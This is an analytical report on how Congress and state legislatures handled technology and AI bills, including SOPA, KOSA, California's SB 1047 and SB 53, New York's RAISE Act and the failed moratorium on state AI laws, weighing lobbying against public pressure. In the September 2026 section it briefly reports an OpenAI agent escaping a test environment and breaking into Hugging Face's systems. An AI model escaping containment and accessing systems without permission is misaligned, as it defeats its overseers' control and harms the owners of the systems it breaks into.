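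Republicans used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. After a repeal, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. The Senate voted for repeal 50 to 48 on 23 March, the House followed 215 to 205 on 28 March, and President Trump signed it on 3 April. A news report on the plan had appeared on 8 March, so opponents had less than four weeks to organise.

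Public anger peaked between the Senate and House votes, and it seems to have reduced support for the repeal somewhat in the House. The ten repeals from that year in Center for Progressive Reform's *Narrow Margins to Repeal Rules* passed the House by an average of 232 to 190, while the privacy repeal passed by 215 to 205. In the Senate, which voted before most of the coverage, the privacy repeal got 50 votes, close to the average of 51.

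That gap is roughly the number of Republicans who voted no, which was more than a dozen. Some of them, such as Justin Amash of Michigan, had long records on privacy and might have voted no without any phone calls. Still, if five more Republicans had switched, the House would have tied and the repeal would have failed.

In the House debate, an opponent of the repeal said that most Americans had only one or two broadband providers and that all of these companies backed the repeal (Congressional Record, 2017). That was an exaggeration, because several small providers opposed it, but the large ones were united. Their supporters argued that the rules were stricter on providers than on websites. Marsha Blackburn, then a Republican representative from Tennessee, led the repeal in the House. She later became the Senate's leading advocate of the Kids Online Safety Act, so her stance towards technology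 companies depended a good deal on the issue.

### Sex trafficking and the Internet Association

A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied it to Backpage, a classified advertising site, and blocked a suit by young women whom traffickers had sold through its listings. A Senate investigation then concluded that Backpage had knowingly edited advertisements to hide signs of trafficking. The law known as FOSTA-SESTA allowed more civil suits and state prosecutions against sites involved in sex trafficking, and created a federal crime of running a site to promote prostitution.

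The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, opposed the Senate bill when Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in August 2017. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $18 million in lobbying that year, more than any other company. But Oracle, a software company that was fighting Google in court, backed the bill early. In November the sponsors narrowed the definition of taking part in trafficking, and the Internet Association endorsed the bill.

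The House passed the bill by 388 to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2 in March. The companies had stopped fighting the bill and had obtained wording they could accept. The roll calls therefore don't reflect their lobbying, which may have weakened the law.

Survivors and their families, rather than a flood of calls, brought the problem to members' attention. Groups representing sex workers warned that websites would shut down services used to screen clients, but few members wanted to vote against a bill with "sex trafficking" in its title. The Justice Department also told the House that part of the text raised constitutional concerns, but this did not delay the bill. The FBI seized Backpage under existing laws five days before President Trump signed the bill.

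### The antitrust bill that never got a floor vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Amazon, for instance, could not have ranked its own goods unfairly above those of other sellers. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 to 6 in January 2022, with five Republicans joining all 11 Democrats. The Justice Department endorsed it that March.

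Meta and Amazon each reported spending about $20 million on lobbying in 2021, across all issues, and the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2022 that industry groups had spent some $36 million on advertisements against the bill. Smaller companies such as Yelp and the search engine DuckDuckGo backed it but could not match that spending. The advertisements warned that the law would break services people liked, including Amazon's free Prime delivery. Such warnings relied on what Culpepper and Thelen call platform power, the political influence companies gain from consumers' attachment to their services, although the industry had to advertise to make use of it.

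Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said he supported the bill and would bring it to a vote, but he never did. Klobuchar said she had the votes, while Schumer reportedly told donors that she did not. Both could have been sincere, because some senators who had voted yes in committee had said they wanted changes first, and four Democrats asked for amendments to protect platforms' moderation of harmful posts. With the Senate split 50–50, the bill needed at least ten Republican votes. A vote would also have taken days that Democrats wanted for other bills, and their candidates in close races had little to gain from a fight with technology companies a few months before an election.

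Nobody can tell from the record whether the money stopped the bill. It could have won over wavering Democrats, or only made Schumer less willing to hold a vote he already had reasons to avoid. Congress did pass some much narrower antitrust measures that December in a large spending bill. They raised the fees for large mergers and helped states keep antitrust suits in the courts they chose.

### TikTok's users phone Congress

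The TikTok law barred the app from American app stores unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold it. Supporters argued that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024.

Two days later, hours before the House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote, TikTok showed many American users a full-screen message saying that Congress was planning a total ban, with a field for their ZIP code and a button to call their representative. Congressional offices received so many calls that some switched off their phones. Staff said that many callers were schoolchildren, that some did not seem to know whom they had called and that a few threatened to harm themselves. After a classified briefing, the committee approved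 the bill 50 to 0.

The committee approved the TikTok bill unanimously on the day of the calls, and the full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65. Krishnamoorthi, who had an interest in that account as a sponsor, said afterwards that the calls had hardened the support of colleagues who were only leaning towards a yes. Nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the calls, and some of the 50 Democrats and 15 Republicans who voted no may have listened to their callers. But the committee vote makes it hard to argue that the calls helped TikTok much.

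The SOPA protest had turned websites' audiences into callers in much the same way, but thousands of sites with different owners joined the 2012 blackout, while the 2024 calls came from one company's app. Many of the 2024 callers were too young to vote, and offices weigh messages partly by how likely the sender is to vote or donate. TikTok described the bill as a ban although it allowed a sale, which made callers easier to dismiss as misinformed. The campaign hurt the company most by supporting the sponsors' argument, since it showed that a firm under Chinese ownership could get huge numbers of Americans to contact their government in a single morning.

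ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reported spending about $8.7 million on lobbying in 2023, and Jeff Yass, one of the largest Republican donors, owned a large stake in the company through his investment firm. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app as president, opposed the bill. Even so, 197 House Republicans voted for it. Their leaders backed it, and too many members of both parties voted for it for any donor to punish them all.

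The Senate was slower to act. In April House leaders revised the bill to give ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and attached it to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18, so the vote is a poor guide to support for the TikTok measure alone. President Biden signed the package the next day. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed enforcing it while he arranged a sale.

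### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill. Cruz took up the issue after a classmate of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, made fake nude pictures of her.

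The Senate passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, by unanimous consent in February 2025, so there was no roll call. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Meta and Snap were among the companies supporting it, and no major platform campaigned against it. Large platforms already removed such images under their own rules, so the law required fairly little change from them. Digital rights groups warned that people would abuse the 48-hour rule to take down lawful posts, but they lacked money and had few sympathetic members in Congress.

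The same bill had failed four months earlier. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and negotiators added it to a large government funding bill, which collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the whole package. Public support for it was almost as high in December as in April. The main changes were that Cruz now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, Congress had time for the bill, and Melania Trump had made it her cause.

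### Four years of the Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require far more of companies. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, including harm from design features such as endless scroll. Companies that failed to do so could face legal action. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the bill in 2022.

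The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in July 2024. Clarksville Online (2024) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn credited more than 240 organisations and hundreds of parents who had paid for their own trips to Washington. Meta, the owner of Instagram, opposed the bill. That December, X helped to rewrite it to meet concerns about free speech, according to CT Mirror (2024), and X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the new text. In *Blackburn on Fox Business* (2024), published by her office, Blackburn said the House had enough votes to pass the bill and urged Republican leaders to hold a vote, but they refused and the bill died.

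House Speaker Mike Johnson gave free speech as his reason for objecting to the bill. Some civil liberties groups made the same argument, warning that platforms afraid of fines would remove useful material, such as material about being gay or eating healthily. Meta helped derail the bill, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Its lobbying may have persuaded Johnson or only reinforced an objection he already had. Blackburn's claim that the bill had enough votes was part of her effort to bring it to a vote, and no vote was held to test it.

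The bill came back in 2025, and the House committee rewrote it without the duty of care. The new version, the KIDS Act, cleared the committee in March 2026 on a party-line vote of 28 to 24, according to The Washington Times (2026). The chair, Brett Guthrie, and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed on a compromise that let states pass stricter laws. Bereaved parents were pivotal in those talks, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. One of them, Maurine Molak, whose son killed himself after online bullying, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times. The parents still could not get the duty of care restored.

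On 29 June the House passed the compromise by 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, only 11 votes more than the required two-thirds, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported. The no votes are hard to interpret because the bill's critics included people who thought it too weak to hold companies to account and others who thought it gave officials too much power over speech. Senators Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, objected that parts of it could still block lawsuits by injured children, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

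Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA in June, joining Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest among the bill's supporters. Fight for the Future, which opposes KOSA, listed these companies in its *Statement* (2026) to discredit the bill. Meta was reportedly responding to a deal that would also have overridden state AI laws and required Apple and Google to verify ages in their app stores. It had lobbied for a clause giving companies immunity from child-harm claims, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The conditions attached to Meta's support could have been worth far more than the $26.3 million it spent on lobbying in 2025, the most of any technology company.

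The Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version by voice vote that summer. The bill had 75 co-sponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, 15 more than the number of votes needed to end debate. The difficulty was floor time, because as of 21 July the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, by Duball's (2026) count in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Majority leader John Thune might not want to use several of them on a bill that House leaders rejected.

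On 26 August Meta settled with US states over claims that the design of Facebook and Instagram harmed children. It agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products, and a Meta official said the deal was meant to lead to "basically the same place" as KOSA. The settlement binds only Meta, so the company now has a reason to want Congress to impose the same rules on its competitors.

### The seven cases compared

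| Bill | Public attention | Constituent contact | Companies and money | Leaders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Very high | Mass protest against | Film and music for, internet companies against | Reid planned a vote, then dropped it | No floor vote |
| Privacy repeal, 2017 | Late surge | Little time to organise | Providers, advertisers and technology companies for | Republicans for | Law: House 215–205, Senate 50–48 |
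| FOSTA-SESTA, 2018 | Moderate | Survivors and families for | Internet Association against, then for | Both parties for | Law: House 388–25, Senate 97–2 |
| AICOA, 2022 | Modest | Industry advertising against | Largest platforms against, smaller rivals for | Schumer never scheduled it | No floor vote |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Very high | Mass calls against | ByteDance against | House leaders and Biden for, Trump against | Law: House 352–65, Senate 79–18 with foreign aid |
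| Take It Down, 2025 | Moderate | Victims for | Major platforms for or silent | Both parties and the Trumps for | Law: House 409–2, Senate without a roll call |
| KOSA, 2022–2026 | High | Bereaved parents for | Meta against until 2026, several others for | Senate leaders for in 2024, House leaders against the duty of care | Senate 91–3 in 2024; weaker House bill 267–117 in 2026; not law by late August |

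Companies that wanted to stop a bill succeeded only when it stayed off the floor, as PIPA, AICOA and the 2024 version of KOSA did. KOSA is the strongest evidence that lobbying stopped a bill, because 91 senators had already voted for it. AICOA is weaker evidence because leaders schedule bills they expect to pass. If it lacked the votes, it would have stayed off the floor even without lobbying. The way leaders schedule bills also partly explains the large winning margins in the table.

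Division within an industry mattered less consistently. The united companies won in 2017, and FOSTA-SESTA's opponents lost the support of their main trade group before the bill passed. But AICOA also split the industry, and the largest platforms still prevailed, as did the phone and cable companies in the 2006 vote on network neutrality. KOSA remained stalled even after Microsoft, X and Snap had backed it. In several of these cases, the winners were the companies defending existing law. A company seems most vulnerable when it stands almost alone, as ByteDance did.

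All four bills about child safety, sex trafficking, abusive images or national security won at least one lopsided vote. The only other bill to reach the floor, the privacy repeal, passed narrowly. But with only five bills, the one narrow vote would fall on the privacy repeal by chance a fifth of the time. The evidence that a bill's subject affects whether it becomes law is weaker still. Three of the four safety and security bills became law, compared with one of the other three. If subject made no difference, at least three of the four laws would come from the safety and security group 37 per cent of the time.

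These calculations treat the seven bills as a random sample, but they are the famous ones. They leave out hundreds of technology bills that died in committee without coverage, so the table probably understates how often companies win quietly. It also cannot separate the effect of a bill's subject from the effect of its cost to industry. The Take It Down Act required large platforms to do little more than they already did, and it passed the House 409 to 2. KOSA dealt with a similar subject, but one provision would have exposed platforms to expensive lawsuits, and the two chambers were still fighting over it four years after the sponsors introduced the bill.

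## What decided the first fights over AI legislation?

Two governors, a few senators and the leaders of Congress decided the first fights over AI legislation, often without a recorded vote. Industry lobbying helped weaken bills in California and New York. State officials and child-safety groups did the most to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025. There is little evidence that calls from ordinary constituents mattered in any of these fights, and in September 2026 widespread alarm about AI did not bring a safety bill to a vote in either chamber of Congress.

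### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

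California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May, before most of the country had heard of it. Over the summer, Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz came out against it. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

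The clearest evidence of influence is in the amendments to the bill. In July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It objected to a new state agency and to lawsuits against companies that had not yet caused any harm. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI still opposed it. Lobbying probably explains the narrower power to sue. The committee might have removed the agency anyway, because its job is to control spending.

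The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Taken literally, that is an argument for a law covering more companies, which the bill's opponents did not want. He had earlier told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, a concern much closer to what the companies were saying.

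A governor's stated reasons are weak evidence of what moved him, because he will prefer reasons that don't make his decision look like a favour. Lobbying, pressure from senior Democrats and fear of losing an important industry would each have led to the same veto. He made one decision about one bill, so there is nothing to compare it with. He had no clear guidance from opinion polls either, because supporters' polls found large majorities for the bill, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more people against it than for it.

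The legislative process favoured opponents of SB 1047. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly, so defeating it there would have meant winning over eight of the 48 members who voted yes. Once it passed, opponents needed only Newsom's veto. Overriding him would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden any governor for more than 40 years.

### The 99 to 1 vote

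In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the package 215 to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no because of it.

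In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban on state AI laws to fit the rules for budget bills, which require provisions to affect federal money. States that kept their AI laws would have lost access to certain federal funds. AI companies and investors lobbied for the ban.

Much of the resistance to the AI moratorium came from Republicans outside Congress. In the last week of June, 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors sent letters urging John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to drop it, according to TechYes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote a newspaper article against it. The conservative lawyer Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against it on Bannon's show. The governors had advantages that few lobbyists can match, because they had won elections in the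 senators' own states, often for the same party, and were defending their own powers.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), changed course more visibly than any other senator. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses, which Tennessee had protected in 2024. But the exemption did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and 130 organisations pointed out in a letter that state child-safety laws could still fall under the ban. Cruz refused to remove the phrase, and the next day Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying that without federal protections "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". IAPP's *A view from DC* concludes that the letter appears to have prompted her reversal.

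This is the best evidence in any of these fights that an advocacy campaign moved a particular legislator. The letter identified a specific phrase, the reversal followed almost at once, and her public explanation matched the letter. Her decision was also risky, because Cruz chaired the committee that controlled her bill, KOSA. A month later the committee had still not taken it up, and Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) described a "messy fallout" between her and Cruz. But she had other reasons to oppose the ban. Five weeks after the vote she announced that she was running for governor, an office whose powers the ban would have limited. The groups were also telling a committed ally how a clause would work, which is closer to Hall and Deardorff's legislative subsidy than to changing anyone's mind.

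In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, so opponents needed only four of the 53 Republicans, and several besides Blackburn had already objected. Once the ban was sure to lose, the other Republicans had no reason to be on record for it. Tech Oversight's *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up* points out that even Cruz voted to strike it. The 48 Republican votes beyond the four needed therefore show very little about what those senators wanted.

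The rules for budget bills also mattered because they let any senator force votes on amendments. Thune could not protect the ban by preventing a floor vote on it, the way leaders had prevented votes on several of the internet bills described earlier. A ban hidden in an ordinary must-pass bill would have been harder to remove.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the calls that senators' offices received. Bannon's audience may well have phoned in large numbers, but callers, governors writing letters and child-safety campaigners all asked for the same thing in the same few weeks, and the record doesn't show how much each of them mattered.

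### What two governors would sign

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured making companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Wiener reworked a new bill, SB 53, around these ideas. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

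New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December, then proposed replacing much of it with language from California's new law. She signed it after the sponsors agreed to pass amendments in the new year.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul, December 2025 |
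|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over $100 million to train a model | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million on computing for training | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
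| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 1047's maximum penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed. Hochul's version cut them to $1 million and $3 million. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

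In both states the governor got a law that required companies to publish more and restricted them less. The companies had lobbied for this, and in New York they had also argued that states should have the same rules. By December a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives had named Bores, who was running for Congress, as a target, and Hochul was about to seek re-election. Lobbying and fear of election spending are both plausible influences on her, but so is a governor's ordinary wish to avoid a law that companies might challenge in court or blame for leaving the state. The bargaining took place in private, but the public record shows that the sponsors gave up the ban on risky releases to get a signature, and that no legislator had to vote against safety.

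Some of the cuts were not permanent. Newsom later signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). SB 1047 required the ability to shut a model down, but neither of these laws does. Illinois enacted its own safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. In Kang's study of energy policy, by contrast, failed proposals almost never came back.

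Divisions among the companies probably helped. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, while OpenAI wants states to settle on a common baseline. When a company endorses a safety bill that would regulate it, a legislator can cite the endorsement to colleagues as evidence that the bill is workable.

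### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump had called in November for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws. Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, stood beside him (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

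A president cannot override state laws by decree. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome ones, and states with those laws could lose some broadband money. Officials were also to draft a federal law that would preempt the state laws.

The order shows that support for preemption was stronger in the White House than in Congress, which had just rejected the idea twice in six months, but it does not show why. Sacks is a technology investor who had long held these views, so appointing him may have mattered more than any later lobbying. Opponents still influenced the text, which said that the proposed federal law should not override state protections for children. Child safety was the issue on which Blackburn's deal with Cruz had collapsed.

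State legislators do not seem to have been deterred. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 the following May. Sponsors elsewhere may have quietly dropped bills because they feared losing federal money, and those cases would be much harder to find.

### Why the Great American AI Act stalled

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They tried to give each side its priority by combining federal safety rules for the largest AI developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined Obernolte and Trahan.

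Much of the draft's safety half came from state law. It applied to developers with revenue over $500 million, and defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 has nearly identical thresholds. The draft went further than SB 53 by requiring companies to accept audits twice a year from organisations licensed by a federal centre.

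Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, but the federal government could have taken over any of their cases by filing its own.

The preemption the House passed in May 2025 covered nearly all state AI laws for ten years. The Senate deal shortened it to five years, and this draft, a year after the House vote, shortened it to three and limited it to state laws on AI development. The sponsors presented the narrower version as a compromise, and the 99 to 1 vote had given them good reason to offer one.

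Each half of the trade nonetheless drove away people the other half might have attracted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected the reactions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the audits but opposed preemption. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the bill a giveaway to the industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". A House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

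Advocates also tried to put pressure on Trahan through her own voters. In the week of the release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, began advertising in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. She published the draft anyway, but the text was already finished when the advertisements began, so they are a poor test of whether such pressure works. Earlier criticism of her over preemption may have helped narrow the draft's preemption language.

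Leaders then took no action on the proposal. Boudreaux (2026), in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, reports that leaders of both parties responded coolly and said they wanted something more robust than a piecemeal approach. No federal AI framework had left a committee in either chamber by August. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. Its six sponsors were the same members who had released the draft in June, so seven weeks of public comment had added no sponsors.

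Unions, safety groups, House Democrats and states' rights conservatives opposed the bill more loudly than any company did, mostly because of preemption. However, the companies' earlier push for preemption had led many Republicans to see it as a condition for a federal law. The public statements show who objected to the draft, but not whether leaders held it back because of those objections, the White House's doubts or the approaching election.

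### The September 2026 stall

Events over the summer gave safety advocates about as much public attention as they could have hoped for. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking governments to preserve the option of slowing AI development. In early September current and former Anthropic researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade.

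Some senators responded quickly. Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and LaCasse reports that people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. These sources were anonymous and may have wanted the senators to look responsive. But Thune was the majority leader, so the attention had reached someone with power over the outcome.

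The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The draft therefore revived the bargain that had just failed in the House, with stronger terms on both sides. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described a split over how far the bill should go.

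In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson was the obstacle. On 13 September he said Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Few proposals before Congress would have imposed one. The FRONTIER Act dealt with audits, and a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have required developers to be able to shut their systems down. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development but had not introduced it.

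CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported on 14 September that a group of House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Two days later, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, signed a letter asking him to do so. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). A letter cannot force a vote, unlike a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures and a bill that has spent 30 legislative days in committee. The FRONTIER Act was eight weeks old, and the August recess had taken up part of that time.

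The House left for seven weeks without voting on AI regulation. Lack of time does not fully explain this. Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, reported that Johnson was planning a vote that same week on a bill to stop data centres from raising people's electricity costs, so leaders could find time for an AI issue that affected voters' bills. Leaving also spared Republicans from having to choose, in a recorded vote, between their President, who opposed regulation, and a worried public. If an AI accident had followed, an opponent could have blamed a member for belonging to the majority, but not for voting against regulation.

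The bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his own AI safety bill, and a Republican objected. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

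The evidence here suggests that agenda control and the President's position decided these fights. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) put Trump's opposition in its headline summary. Duball had described Trump's approval as the likely last step before Cruz could advance a separate package on AI and children's safety. Industry opposition explains the events less well, because on 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". A company could ask for a law in public and resist its strongest clauses in private, and lobbying reports would not reveal this because they do not state what companies asked for.

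Congress had only eight days between OpenAI's email and the start of the recess, and it rarely passes disputed legislation that quickly, so the stall doesn't show that public attention is useless either. California's legislators moved that fast on privacy in 2018, but they faced a ballot deadline. In September 2026 the nearest deadline was the election, which gave members a reason to go home and campaign.

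### What advocates' own records can show

Campaign groups' records could fill some of these gaps. ControlAI, a London-based group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, has published an account of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Its staff reported that very few of the parliamentarians were up to date on AI and its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's call for regulation.

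This is decent evidence that a small group can get meetings and signatures, and the signatures are public, so anyone can check them. Many legislators have heard little about a subject before it becomes partisan, which may be why a first briefing seems to achieve more than the extra briefings did in Camp and colleagues' experiments.

The record is much weaker evidence that the briefings changed minds. Legislators who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more worried than those who decline, and some would have signed without one. The same selection occurs in friendly giving, where donors give money instead of time. Signing also commits a legislator to little. By the end of 2025, Parliament had passed no law of the kind ControlAI wanted, and the 100 supporters were fewer than one in ten of the members of its two chambers. The British experience also may not apply to Congress,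 where members have larger staffs and far more lobbyists competing for their time.

A group could make its records much more informative with little extra work. It would list every office it planned to approach, including those that later refused, and randomly choose which half to contact in the first six months and which in the next six. After the first six months, it would compare how many offices in each half had co-sponsored a bill or signed a statement. Even with all 435 House offices, this comparison would miss small effects on an evenly divided question, as would a trial of constituents' calls. It could detect smaller effects on co-sponsorship, because few members sponsor any given bill. If 5 per cent of the uncontacted offices co-sponsored, the group could reliably detect a rise to about 13 per cent.

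The same records could help with the harder question of what moved Blackburn or Hochul. With dated notes of who met which official, what they asked for and which words later changed, researchers could match requests to amendments, as they can with Anthropic's published letters on SB 1047. Companies have more of these notes but much less reason to publish them.

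## What has the AI industry's political spending bought?

The AI industry's largest super PAC network wants light national rules that override state laws, but Congress has so far passed none. The network spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost a New York primary in June 2026, but the winner promised much the same AI regulation as he did. The network's side lost the competitive November race where it spent the most. The spending may still have earned goodwill among safe incumbents or made other legislators more cautious, but election results would not show either effect.

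### How much have the companies spent?

*Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports an advocacy group's estimate for the first quarter of 2026. If the estimate covers every calendar day, the companies spent about $20 million that quarter. Projected from that quarter alone, their spending would reach about $62 million by the end of September. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* puts lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chip designer Nvidia at $50.9 million, probably for 2025. If that is the year, Meta accounted for more than half. Lobbying reports do not divide spending by issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either total concerned AI.

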